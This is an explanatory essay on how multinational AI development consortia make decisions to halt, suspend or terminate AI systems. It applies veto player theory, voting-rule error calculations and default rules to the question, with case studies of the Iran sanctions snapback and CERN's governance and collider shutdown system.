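# Veto Players and Halt Decisions in Multinational AI Development Consortia

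## Veto players and the power to stop a joint project

A multinational AI consortium is a project in which two or more governments or companies jointly own, fund or govern the development of an artificial intelligence system. The partners may share a data centre, a budget, research staff or the finished model. A founding agreement, such as a treaty, a shareholders' contract or a set of statutes, sets out how they make decisions, including whether to stop the project. They may consider stopping because a model is better at breaking into computers than they expected, behaves in ways that nobody on the staff can explain, or costs more than it is worth. Rules the partners wrote years earlier strongly influence who can stop the work, who can prevent a stop and how long the decision takes.

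A halt decision can mean several things. An emergency stop cuts off a running system within seconds or minutes. Somebody on site or an automatic device has to make it because there is no time to call a meeting, and a mistaken one may waste some hours of computing. A suspension pauses training or use while the partners investigate, and everyone expects the work to resume. Withdrawal from use takes a finished model away from its users, but the model's weights (the numbers a computer needs to run it) still exist, so a partner with a copy may be able to carry on alone. Termination ends the project. The partners cancel contracts, release the staff and divide what is left, which can be close to impossible to undo if the decision was a mistake.

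A halt often leads to a second decision about whether to restart, and the same veto can then keep the system off. Suppose that every partner must agree to any change. A partner who wants the system to run can block a vote to switch it off. But if an operator has already cut the power, a partner who wants the system to stay off can block the restart. Veto player theory, a branch of political science, covers this kind of situation.

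### What a veto player is

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) compares countries by their capacity to change policy. Tsebelis counts veto players, the individuals or collective bodies that must agree to a change of policy, whereas older comparisons contrasted presidential with parliamentary systems, or two-party with multi-party ones. Institutional veto players, such as the House, the Senate and the president in the United States, get their position from the constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. No constitution gives a small coalition party a veto, but it can bring down the government by leaving, so its partners usually need its consent. Tsebelis quotes a leader of the Danish liberals on life in such a coalition: "We could stop everything we did not like."

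A consortium can have both institutional and partisan veto players. Its founding agreement may require the consent of each member government, or of a council and a director, which makes them institutional veto players. A partisan veto player might be the smaller party in a member's governing coalition. If that party objects to the project, it can bind the government's delegate even though the consortium's statutes don't mention it.

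The starting point for any decision is the status quo, the policy already in force. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, concedes that "default outcome" would be more exact, since what matters is what happens if nobody agrees. In most legislatures that is the old policy, but in a consortium it need not be, as the next section explains. Every veto player compares each alternative with the status quo and rejects whatever it likes less. The alternatives that no player rejects form the winset. A large winset leaves many ways to change course, while a small one permits only small changes, which the partners may not bother with if changing anything takes effort. Tsebelis calls this resistance to significant change policy stability.

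The size of the winset depends on the number of veto players, the distance between their positions, and the cohesion of each collective player. Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because the newcomer can only reject alternatives the others would accept. Moving veto players further apart tends to shrink it. A collective veto player whose members disagree is easier to move than a united one, since different majorities within it may support different changes. Tsebelis adds that party leaders have more room to compromise when they negotiate first and bring the finished deal home for approval than when the party settles its position beforehand. A government delegate who arrives at a consortium meeting with binding instructions from the capital therefore has little room to compromise.

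All of this assumes that each partner's consent is necessary. A council that decides by majority is a single collective veto player, and none of its members holds a veto alone. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the European Union as an example. Until the Single European Act of 1987, its governments in practice decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. After switching to qualified majorities, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. Absences can restore some of the members' veto power if a proposal needs a majority of all members. When a third are absent, three quarters of those present must vote for it, and when half are absent, everyone present must.

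The core, a concept related to the winset, is the set of policies that nobody can change because at least one required party would object to each possible change. When everyone must agree and each partner has one clear preference, the core is what economists call the Pareto set, the policies from which any departure leaves somebody worse off. On a single scale, it is the range between the preferred policies of the two most extreme partners.

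The core also yields the absorption rule, which Tsebelis's 1995 article applied only to bodies of identical political composition, such as two chambers with the same party majorities, which count as one veto player. Tsebelis later proved a broader version, showing that a new veto player whose preferred policy lies within the Pareto set of the existing ones changes nothing, wherever the status quo is. The new player has a formal veto but never objects to a proposal that all the others support.

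### A worked example

Suppose a consortium tests its system for dangerous abilities on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more danger. The partners have to set the score at which operators must stop the system. The current threshold is a lenient 90. Three partners would prefer 30, 40 and 50, and all three must agree to any change. Each partner minds a threshold that is too high exactly as much as one that is too low by the same number of points.

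Each partner accepts any threshold closer to its own preference than 90 is. The partner at 50 is 40 points away from the status quo and therefore accepts anything between 10 and 90. In general a partner who prefers *x* accepts the range from 2*x* − 90 up to 90, a formula that Steffen Ganghof (2003) uses in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, a critical review of the field. For the partners at 30 and 40 the lower end falls below zero, so they accept every threshold on the scale that is under 90. The winset is what the three ranges have in common: 10 to 90. (At the end points someone is indifferent, so strictly speaking the winset lies just inside them.)

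| Partners' preferred thresholds | Winset when the status quo is 90 | Core |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50 | 10 to 90 | 30 to 50 |
| 30, 40, 42, 50 | 10 to 90 | 30 to 50 |
| 30, 40, 50, 80 | 70 to 90 | 30 to 80 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50 | 10 to 90 | 20 to 50 |
| 40, 80 | 70 to 90 | 40 to 80 |

A fourth partner at 42 falls between the existing partners and is absorbed, leaving the winset unchanged. A fourth partner at 80 would instead cut the winset from 80 points to 20, because it is only ten points from the status quo and accepts nothing below 70. Ten partners spread between 30 and 50 would have more freedom to tighten the rule than two partners at 40 and 80. The distance between partners therefore matters more than their number, which is probably the theory's most useful result for anyone drafting a founding agreement.

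The partner at 20 lies outside the core of the original three, yet adding it leaves the winset unchanged, because it dislikes a threshold of 90 even more than they do. Had the status quo been very strict, say 10, the three would have had a winset from 10 to 50, and the newcomer would have cut it to between 10 and 30. Absorption guarantees that a new partner won't shrink the winset whatever the status quo, but the effect of a partner outside the core depends on the status quo at the time of the decision.

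Which policy the partners choose from the winset depends on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis calls a veto player who can present the others with a take-it-or-leave-it offer an agenda setter. With three partners, an agenda setter at 30 can propose 30 and get it, since the partner at 50 still prefers that to 90, while an agenda setter at 50 can get 50. Once the partner at 80 joins, the best any of the other three can get is just above 70, while the partner at 80 can get 80. The choice of agenda setter could shift the outcome by up to 20 points with three partners, but only by about ten with four. Tsebelis argues more generally that the harder policy is to change, the less it matters who controls the agenda.

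Suppose the four settle on a threshold of 71. Because 71 lies inside their core, which runs from 30 to 80, it stays in place. Three of the four would prefer a much stricter rule, but they cannot get one unless the fourth changes its mind or leaves.

Actual agreements cover several issues, and partners who are close on one can be far apart on another. Tsebelis gives the example of coalitions of social democrats and Christian democrats, who may agree on pension reform but be unable to compromise on religious schooling. Partners in a consortium might likewise agree on the threshold for stopping but disagree about who pays for the idle computers.

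### The rule and the stop itself

The example concerns a standing rule about when to stop. A consortium also has to decide whether to stop a particular system on a particular day, and that decision has no intermediate values to bargain over. The system keeps running unless everyone whose consent is necessary prefers to stop it.

If the four partners would stop a system at scores of 30, 40, 50 and 80, three of them want to stop a system that scores 60. If the rule still sets the threshold at 90, stopping early requires a special decision, and the system keeps running because the partner at 80 does not agree. If the rule sets the threshold at 50, operators must stop the system unless the partner at 80 persuades all the others to raise it. The partners' opinions are the same in both cases, but the threshold determines which side must get the others' agreement.

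A partner who cares about being able to stop the project therefore has good reason to negotiate the halting rule early, before anyone knows which system it will affect. Partners also have time to bargain over the rule that they would not have when deciding whether to halt. Tsebelis similarly observes that the American system, with several veto players whose positions are far apart, would be "completely inappropriate" for setting interest rates, so politicians delegated the task to a central bank whose board decides by simple majority. More generally, Tsebelis recommends many veto players where stability is valuable and a single one where speed is. In a consortium, all partners would agree on the rule and one body, perhaps one person, would apply it. Some agreements go further and give a single partner a trigger right, the power to start a halt without the others' consent.

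Some kinds of decision are also harder to make than others. The chapter *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* distinguishes ordinary policy changes, constitutional amendments, and the replacement of a whole constitution, each harder than the one before. A consortium has similar levels. Stopping one training run is a decision under the existing rules, changing the threshold amends those rules, and removing a partner's veto means renegotiating the founding agreement, probably with that partner's consent.

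Partners who delegate may give up more control than they expect. When veto players disagree, they cannot unite to overrule an interpretation of their rules that falls inside their core, so whoever interprets the rules gains freedom. Tsebelis uses this to explain why the European Court of Justice made its most important decisions while governments needed unanimity to legislate, and why its role declined after they moved to qualified majorities. The director of a divided consortium could gain the same freedom. If the stopping rule is vague and the director reads it as requiring a stop at 45, partners at 30 and 50 will never agree on a correction.

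The usual rules for counting veto players leave out the power to delay, so it needs separate attention. Tsebelis does not treat the British House of Lords as a veto player, since it can only postpone a law and the Commons can eventually override it. Yet he also reports cases in which the Lords killed a bill by delaying it until an election. An emergency stop may be needed within minutes, so a partner entitled to 48 hours of consultation has a veto in practice during that time, even without a formal one.

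Tsebelis deliberately takes no position on whether vetoes are good or bad, because people who like the status quo will want it to be hard to change and people who dislike it will want it to be easy to change. While a dangerous system is running, every additional veto over stopping it is a hazard, but once it is off and there is commercial pressure to restart it, an additional veto over the restart may be a protection.

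### How partners differ

In veto player theory, distance means how far apart the players' preferred policies are. Partners in a consortium also differ in information, contribution, legal system and exposure to harm. These differences affect a decision to halt mostly by changing what each partner prefers or by creating a veto that the statutes do not mention.

Ganghof distinguishes people's preferences about outcomes, such as safety or economic growth, from their preferences about policies, which they derive from the outcomes they want and their beliefs about what each policy will do. Two partners may be equally afraid of an accident and still want thresholds of 40 and 80, because one believes that a score of 60 indicates real danger and the other thinks the test overstates the risk. The partner whose engineers run the tests will often know more than a partner who reads a summary. Such differences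 are perhaps the easiest to resolve, since shared test data could bring the two closer without either giving up anything it values.

A partner that has supplied most of the money or chips loses the most when the machines stand idle, and it can threaten to take its resources elsewhere. Some founding agreements account for this with weighted voting, in which votes count in proportion to money, use or another measure. Even without weighted voting, a large contributor has strong bargaining power whenever the others cannot continue without it.

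Partners who agree on a principle can still decide differently because their legal duties differ. Ganghof describes how German political parties and the country's Constitutional Court both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. The parties, mindful of budgets and elections, nearly always end up favouring unequal treatment. The judges look for a legally defensible answer and may insist on equality, which has made the court a crucial veto player on taxes. A consortium whose facility stands in one country faces the same problem, because that country's law applies on the site and its regulators may have a legal duty to close an unsafe installation regardless of how the partners' council has voted.

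Exposure to harm may be the most awkward difference. One government might gain from a model that its own companies use every day, while another bears most of the risk because the model is better at attacking the kind of software its hospitals run on. The two could agree about every fact and still choose different thresholds for halting the project. How the differences are distributed also matters. If the largest contributor is also the host, the best informed partner and the one least exposed to harm, it will probably disagree with the others on every question. If different partners hold these positions, they have more to trade with one another.

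### Objections to the theory

Veto player theory is weakest as a guide to consortia in its treatment of trading. Tsebelis assumes that nobody accepts a worse policy in return for money or a favour on another issue. He does not deny that such deals happen, but argues that allowing them in the theory would make systematic analysis impossible, because nearly every outcome becomes acceptable to someone if the offer is good enough. Ganghof agrees that almost no general conclusions would hold without the assumption. This is a fair reason to build the model this way, but it is no reason to believe that partners in an expensive joint project will refrain from bargaining over contracts, jobs and budget shares.

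In the example, moving the threshold from 90 to 50 brings the rule 40 points closer to what each of the partners at 30, 40 and 50 wants, a total gain of 120 points. The partner at 80 loses 20. If a point is worth roughly the same to everybody, the three gain enough to compensate the fourth several times over, so the veto at 80 makes the change expensive but doesn't rule it out. It is therefore safer to read the winset as what partners can agree on without paying one another. Payments take time to negotiate, though, and a partner must trust that they will arrive, so they should help much more with changing the standing rule than with an urgent stop. Partners can also use payments to buy consent to keep a system running.

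Ganghof's main concern about the literature is that preferences are hard to observe. Researchers infer what a government wants from what it does, then use the inferred preference to explain the same behaviour, which Ganghof calls a "permanent threat of circularity". Researchers with enough freedom to decide who counts as a veto player can also make a veto explanation fit any result. One study of pension reform, for instance, found that a British government had made concessions even though it faced no formal veto player, and the researcher kept the veto explanation by splitting the executive into several players.

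Tsebelis argues that predicting an exact outcome requires knowing the veto players' preferences, the status quo and who sets the agenda, but that predicting stability requires less information. The theory predicts stability when there are many veto players whose preferences are far apart. It does not predict change when there are few, since people who are free to act may not want to. Researchers still have to estimate the distances between preferences, and Tsebelis's own statistical tests rely on rough expert ratings of political parties.

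Preferences can also change, and a shock may change several partners' preferences at once. After the American tax reform of 1986, other rich countries cut their rates, and some left-wing governments cut them as far as conservative ones did. Ganghof concludes that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve, so old differences between parties stopped mattering. A serious AI accident could shift preferences in a consortium in the same way. If it moved the partner at 80 to 55, the winset would widen from 70–90 to 20–90 without any change in formal powers. A partner whose veto seems immovable in calm periods may drop it quickly after an accident, but by then the harm the partners wanted to prevent may already have happened.

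Another difficulty is that partners may care about more than policy. In the basic model, a veto player accepts any improvement, however slight. Ganghof points out that an opposition party may refuse a modest improvement because the government would get the credit. He measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a party will accept in a new policy, divided by the distance from its ideal to the status quo. The basic model sets the ratio at one. If the partner at 80 is a commercial rival of the others and has a ratio of 0.6, it will accept only thresholds within six points of its ideal, and the winset shrinks to between 74 and 86. A small partner anxious to stay in the project might have a ratio of 1.5 and accept 65, a threshold it likes less than the existing one. Companies that cooperate on one model while competing on others could plausibly have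 ratios above or below one.

Some vetoes are not written down. Tsebelis admits that armies, interest groups, courts and well-placed individuals can block decisions, and mentions a chairman of the US Senate's armed services committee who frustrated two presidents. He leaves most of them out because he is comparing many countries over long periods and expects such irregularities to cancel out. In *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis (2025) still attributes constitutional amendments to formal rules, against scholars who credit culture or unwritten norms, but he limits the argument to democracies where the rule of law prevails. Sovereign governments in a joint project may have no court that can enforce the founding agreement, so formal rules could well matter less there.

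The cancelling-out argument does not apply to a single consortium either. Tsebelis acknowledges that in case studies "one must identify all the relevant veto players". For an AI project, these might include the company that operates the data centre, the supplier of its chips, a regulator in the host state and the few engineers who know how to shut the system down safely. Counting them invites the circularity that worries Ganghof, since an analyst can always find one more hidden veto after a decision has failed. A reasonable safeguard is to ask what each candidate could have withheld (a signature, a licence, electricity, staff) and whether the project could have obtained it elsewhere in time.

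## How stopping rules work: defaults, thresholds and errors

A veto protects whatever happens when the partners fail to agree, so its effect on a halt depends on the default. If an agreement lets a system run until the partners decide to stop it, each added veto player makes stopping harder. An agreement can instead require operators to switch the system off after, say, six months unless the partners renew permission to run it. Each added veto player then makes continuing harder. In the earlier example, the partner at 80 could alone keep a system with a score of 60 running. If permission lapsed without everyone's consent, any of the other three could shut it down.

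The number of votes needed to renew a system's operation determines how many partners can stop it. If renewal takes *r* votes out of *n*, then *n* − *r* + 1 partners can shut the system down by withholding theirs. Among seven partners, a unanimity rule for renewal lets any one of them stop the system on a renewal date, and a five-vote rule lets any three stop it. The default also determines the effect of not voting. A delegate who is travelling, undecided or waiting for instructions helps to keep the system running if a stop needs votes in favour, and helps to shut it down if renewal needs them.

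### Why a harsh default can strengthen the proposer

Automatic shutdown, though it seems cautious, can weaken the partners who asked for it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, makes a single proposal. If voters reject it, spending goes to a reversion point that the law sets in advance.

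Voters compare the proposal only with that fallback. Suppose the official needs the support of a voter who would ideally spend 100 and minds overspending as much as underspending. With a fallback, or reversion point, of 60, this voter accepts any budget up to 140, and with a fallback of zero, any budget up to 200. The lower the fallback, the larger the budget the official can get, as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants. Above that level, the official can do no better than the fallback itself.

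Oregon's school districts, which could raise a certain sum without a vote, later provided a test. The state based that sum on each district's 1916 spending, and in many districts it was zero. From 1987 to 1990, a safety net gave districts at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the proposers' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejecting them.

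Romer and Rosenthal concluded that sunset laws, under which a government programme ends unless legislators renew it, can give power to the agency that drafts the renewal. This happens when most legislators would hate to see the programme close and are too busy to review it properly. A consortium could have the same problem. Partners whose hospitals and companies use a model every day may prefer a renewal on bad terms to a lapse, so a director who alone can propose the terms could attach a larger training run or a laxer safety threshold. It would help if any partner could propose different terms, or if the default were milder, such as letting the existing model keep serving its users while no new training can begin.

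### How many partners it should take

Partners who want the same thing can still disagree, because their tests are imperfect. Suppose that seven partners each test a system, and each has a 0.8 probability of raising an alarm if the system is dangerous and a 0.1 probability if it is safe. Assume for now that their errors are independent and that each partner votes as its own test indicates. If *p* is the probability that one partner raises an alarm, the probability that at least *k* do is the sum of C(7, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)⁷⁻ʲ for *j* from *k* to 7, where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* partners out of seven.

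| Alarms needed to stop | Share of dangerous systems stopped | Share of safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 52% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 15% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 85% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 58% | 0.0006% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.00001% |

Requiring unanimity to halt misses about four dangerous systems out of five, even though each partner alone would catch four out of five. Halting on a single alarm catches nearly every dangerous system but also stops half of the safe ones, and after that many false halts, partners will probably start to ignore alarms or try to abolish the right to raise them. Requiring three alarms cuts false halts by a factor of 20 and still misses fewer than one dangerous system in 200.

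The best threshold depends on how harmful each error is. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) solves this problem for organisations choosing among investment projects. Here the "project" is the halt, so a false halt corresponds to accepting a bad project and a missed halt to rejecting a good one. In effect, the paper's condition is that *k* alarms and 7 − *k* clean tests must make danger likely enough to justify stopping. An alarm is eight times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, and a clean test is 4.5 times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. Three alarms and four clean tests therefore multiply the odds of danger by 8³/4.5⁴, or about 1.25, which is very weak evidence. Four alarms and three clean tests multiply the odds by about 45.

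Suppose that one system in a hundred is dangerous. Requiring four alarms before a halt is then best if a missed halt is between about 2 and 80 times as harmful as a false one. Requiring three is best from about 80 to 2,900 times, and requiring two is best from about 2,900 to 100,000 times. Stopping on a single alarm makes sense only above that.

These ratios are a good reason to set different thresholds for different kinds of halt. Missing a necessary emergency stop could easily do thousands of times as much harm as making a needless one, so one or two alarms should be enough to stop the system. Termination should require more votes, and waiting for them carries little danger if the partners have already suspended the system.

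The best threshold rises as a committee grows, though Sah and Stiglitz showed that it rises by less than the number of new members. Founders who write "any two partners" into an agreement may forget to raise the threshold when they admit others. With seven partners, that rule stops 15% of safe systems, but with fourteen it stops 42%.

With two partners, the choice between "either can stop" and "both must agree" depends on what a disagreement indicates, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985) explained in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. The partners' tests will split, with one alarm and one clean result, for 32% of dangerous systems and 18% of safe ones, so a split is weak evidence of danger. If danger and safety are equally likely and both errors are equally harmful, either partner should be able to stop the system. If only one system in a hundred is dangerous, that rule is justified only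 if a missed halt is at least 56 times as harmful as a false one.

Sah and Stiglitz also combined the two arrangements. Six partners could form three pairs, and the system would halt whenever both members of any pair agreed to stop it. This rule catches 95% of dangerous systems and stops 3% of safe ones, which is better on both counts than relying on a single partner. Halting when any three of seven partners raise an alarm does better still, but a pair could be an operator and a government inspector on the same site, who can reach each other in minutes.

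### When partners make the same mistake

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the partners' errors are independent, but partners may run the same tests, hire the same contractor or rely on the developer's own report. Suppose that half the time all seven depend on one source and reach the same verdict, and that the rest of the time their errors are independent. A single-partner trigger then misses one dangerous system in ten, compared with one in 78,000 under full independence. A rule requiring four alarms out of seven catches 88% of dangerous systems instead of 96.7%, and its false halts rise from 0.27% to about 5%. A unanimity rule catches more dangerous systems, 50% instead of 21%, because the partners agree more often.

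In this example, every voting rule misses at least 10% of dangerous systems and halts at least 5% of safe ones. If all seven partners always relied on the same source, every rule would have the same error rates as a single partner. Giving partners their own tests and direct access to the model may therefore help more than further bargaining over votes.

### How long the answers take

Now suppose all seven partners would agree to stop, so only their response times matter. Each takes a day on average to reply, independently of the others. The times follow an exponential distribution, so a partner who has not yet answered is just as likely to answer in the next hour however long it has already taken. The first reply arrives after a seventh of a day on average, the next after another sixth of a day, and so on, so the expected wait for *k* replies is 1/7 + 1/6 + … + 1/(8 − *k*) days.

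| Replies needed | Expected wait if all seven average one day | Expected wait if one of them averages ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 days | 0.16 days |
| 4 | 0.76 days | 0.92 days |
| 6 | 1.59 days | 2.24 days |
| 7 | 2.59 days | 10.3 days |

One slow partner adds about four hours to a decision that needs four of seven replies, and nearly eight days to one that needs all seven. About one time in seven, that partner still hasn't replied after 20 days. Requiring six replies instead of seven avoids most of this delay.

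The table assumes that all the partners consider the question at the same time. Sah and Stiglitz noted that decisions take longer when they pass through an organisation one level at a time. If each partner waits for the previous one to answer, seven replies take seven days on average, or 16 with the slow partner.

Founders can limit such delays by counting silence as consent after two days, which caps the wait unless somebody objects. They can also lower the number of votes needed as time passes, as the satellite consortium Intelsat did for some decisions. If permission to run has to be renewed, a slow partner endangers the project instead. A partner that takes ten days on average to respond will miss the renewal deadline 61% of the time if given five days' notice, and still 5% of the time if given 30.

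Even the quickest vote in the table takes more than three hours on average. That is too slow for an emergency stop, so the partners have to authorise in advance a person or an automated system on site to make one.

### What a partner should infer from being alone

A partner considering stopping a system alone should ask why no other partner has done so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for the group, but they can only roughly estimate the step's value, so it goes ahead if any one of them overestimates it enough. In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of one. If the true value is −1, a single member wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance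 that at least one member does so is about 50% in a group of four, and the same formula gives 70% for a group of seven.

The bias reverses when any member can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes by the UN Security Council's five permanent members, some of which may come from honest misjudgment as well as national interest. Applied to a consortium, their model implies that trigger rights produce too many halts and that requiring unanimity to halt produces too few, even when every partner acts in good faith.

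One remedy is for partners to share their data before anyone acts. Another is for each to discount its own judgment, assuming it is the outlier. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the size of this discount when the values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of one. If two members can act, each should act only if it estimates the step's value to be above 0.54. If four can act, the threshold rises to 1. The members can also decide as a group. In simulations with five members, a majority vote did nearly as well as members who knew the true value. Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide also removed much of the loss, which gives some support to delegating halt decisions to a director.

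Bostrom and colleagues concede that many unilateral acts in history turned out well, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, and the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that objection further. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past may have been so deferential to authority that the unilateralist's curse happened to offset that bias. Halts could be similar, since partners who have spent billions on a system and hope to sell it have strong reasons to keep it running, and a few surplus triggers might partly correct for that. The curse also does less damage when a step is easy to undo, as most emergency stops are.

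In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that requiring unanimity changes how people vote. A juror's vote matters only if it alters the verdict, and when conviction needs unanimity, that happens only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with weak evidence of innocence may therefore reason that the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and vote to convict. If everyone thinks this way, the jury convicts more innocent people than one would expect under unanimity. Making the jury larger removes this error under majority rule but not under unanimity.

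The same logic changes the figures for the seven partners. Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely, that both errors are equally bad, and that a halt requires unanimity. A partner's vote then changes the outcome only if the other six vote to stop. If those six voted to stop only when their own tests raised alarms, danger would be overwhelmingly likely, so a partner with a clean test should ignore its own result and join them. In the equilibrium, where no partner gains by voting differently, a partner with a clean test votes to stop about 70% of the time. The unanimity rule then halts 65% of dangerous systems instead of 21%, and 11% of safe ones instead of almost none.

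When any one partner can trigger a halt, the reasoning is reversed. A partner's decision to halt changes the outcome only if none of the other six acts, which suggests that they found nothing. In equilibrium, a partner whose test raises an alarm therefore triggers a halt only 40% of the time. The rule then stops 93% of dangerous systems and 25% of safe ones, so strategic voting makes both extreme rules less extreme. When a halt requires three alarms out of seven, the best threshold for these odds and losses, each partner does best by reporting what its test found.

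Some government delegates may well hold back a worrying result because they assume the others would have noticed it, even though few will calculate an equilibrium before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) challenges the case against unanimity by allowing jurors to communicate, or allowing a mistrial followed by a new trial. Under certain conditions, jurors then vote sincerely and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Partners who compare their test results before voting could benefit in the same way, although a partner with money at stake has a motive to misreport its own.

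Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, offer a different fix, separating a vote against a proposal from a veto. A proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it, so a partner with mildly unfavourable evidence can vote no without blocking it. They prove that such rules are better for everyone involved than the usual forms of unanimity, and the laboratory experiments they describe for the World Economic Forum (2015) strongly support a closely related rule, unanimity with constructive abstention. A consortium that cannot persuade its members to give up their vetoes could at least adopt a rule of this kind.

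### The Iran snapback

Governments have already used a reversed default against one another. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to reimpose them.

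Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions on Iran by changing what the Council votes on. Any state in the Iran nuclear deal may notify the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one after ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

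Adopting a resolution to continue the sanctions relief takes nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to keep the relief in place. The Council passed the original resolution unanimously, according to the United Nations' press release (2015), so Russia and China agreed to a rule under which their vetoes could not stop the sanctions from returning. They would hardly have agreed to it once the other side was ready to use it.

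The snapback clause in UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal, lets any participating state trigger the return of UN sanctions. The United States tried to use it in 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal in 2018. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and most governments disregarded the US claim. An AI consortium should therefore specify whether a partner that stops paying or withdraws keeps its power to halt the system.

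France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) were still in the deal. In August 2025 they warned that they would use the clause unless they reached a satisfactory solution with Iran by the end of the month, the broadcaster DW reported. They sent their notification on 28 August, "each acting individually in our national capacity" (E3, 2025), although any one of them could have triggered the clause alone. Iran promised to "respond appropriately" (Al-Monitor, 2025), while the United States welcomed the move.

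On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, so it fell short of the nine votes it needed and would have failed even without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned when the 30 days ran out, on the evening of 27 September, New York time, and the E3 welcomed them the next day.

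The 30-day clock worked as its drafters intended, but the decision to start it had taken far longer. The E3 had opened a formal dispute over Iran's conduct on 14 January 2020, more than five and a half years before they started the clock. Using the clause would end the sanctions relief that gave Iran a reason to negotiate, and Iran could retaliate. The E3 also faced a deadline, because the clause was due to expire on 18 October 2025. A trigger right removes the other partners' power to block a stop, but its holder may still hesitate for years if stopping has serious drawbacks and is hard to reverse.

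Iran denied that the sanctions could validly return. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the E3 had bypassed the deal's dispute procedure, and the E3 pointed out that they had started it in 2020. Russia's foreign ministry also called the E3's actions unlawful, in a statement reproduced by Iran Watch (2025). In October 2025 Iran, Russia and China told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the attempt to restore the sanctions had no legal effect.

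The default changed the legal position without anyone's consent, but sanctions work only where governments apply them. A consortium could have the same problem if each partner holds its own copy of the model, since a partner that rejects the halt can keep its copy running. If the only copy sits in one data centre, and the machines shut down at the deadline unless somebody renews their authorisation, the system will be off while the partners argue about whether the halt was valid.

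## CERN: majority votes, a strong director and automatic shutdown

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, has only one of each of its big machines, so nobody can keep a copy running after a halt. For most decisions, no single government has a veto. The laboratory can empty its largest collider of particles in under a third of a millisecond. It closed an earlier collider within weeks, despite possible signs of a major discovery, but took 33 months to end its cooperation with Russia.

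### Who decides what

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote on the governing Council, however much it pays. Germany paid about a fifth of the members' contributions in 2022 but had one vote, the same as the smallest member. The majority needed depends on the subject.

| Decision | Votes needed | With 23 members |
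|---|---|---|
| Most matters | Simple majority of states voting | 12 if all vote |
| Budget | Two-thirds of states voting | 16 if all vote |
| Starting or redefining most programmes, appointing or dismissing the Director-General, excluding a member | Two-thirds of all member states | 16 |
| Admitting a member, amending the Convention | All member states | 23 |

CERN had 23 members when it voted on Russia. When two-thirds of all members must agree, an abstention or absence counts as a no, so eight states can block a proposal without openly opposing it. An ordinary decision can pass with just seven votes if only 12 states attend, the minimum for a meeting.

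The Convention has no separate rule for ending a programme early. Ending one early would probably count as redefining it, which requires approval from two-thirds of all member states and two-thirds of those taking part in the programme. The member states can dissolve CERN by agreement, and dissolution is compulsory if membership falls below five.

The Director-General runs the laboratory and attends Council meetings without a vote. Neither the director nor the staff may take instructions from a government. The Council sets policy and can overrule the director by simple majority, but dismissing a director takes 16 of 23 votes. Because the Council usually meets only about four times a year, the director has a good deal of freedom to act between meetings.

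A member state cannot quickly halt work at CERN by withdrawing. It must give written notice, and its membership lasts until the end of the following calendar year, or longer if it has committed itself to a minimum period in a programme. The Council can exclude a member that fails to meet its obligations. A member also loses its vote, including on halts, once it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, although two-thirds of the members can restore the vote if the cause was beyond that state's control.

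### Stopping the machine

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. Each beam stores up to 362 megajoules at its design strength. *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (Apollonio, Baer and colleagues, 2015) describes simulations in which a stray beam could pass through 20 metres of copper.

No committee could react to a fault in time, so CERN's engineers built a system that lets the beams circulate only while every required signal is present. Monitors on the magnets, the power supplies and the beams send signals that all is well, and controllers around the ring combine them. If a required signal disappears, because a monitor has found a fault or has itself failed, magnets push both beams out of the ring and into large graphite blocks, the only parts of the collider that can absorb them.

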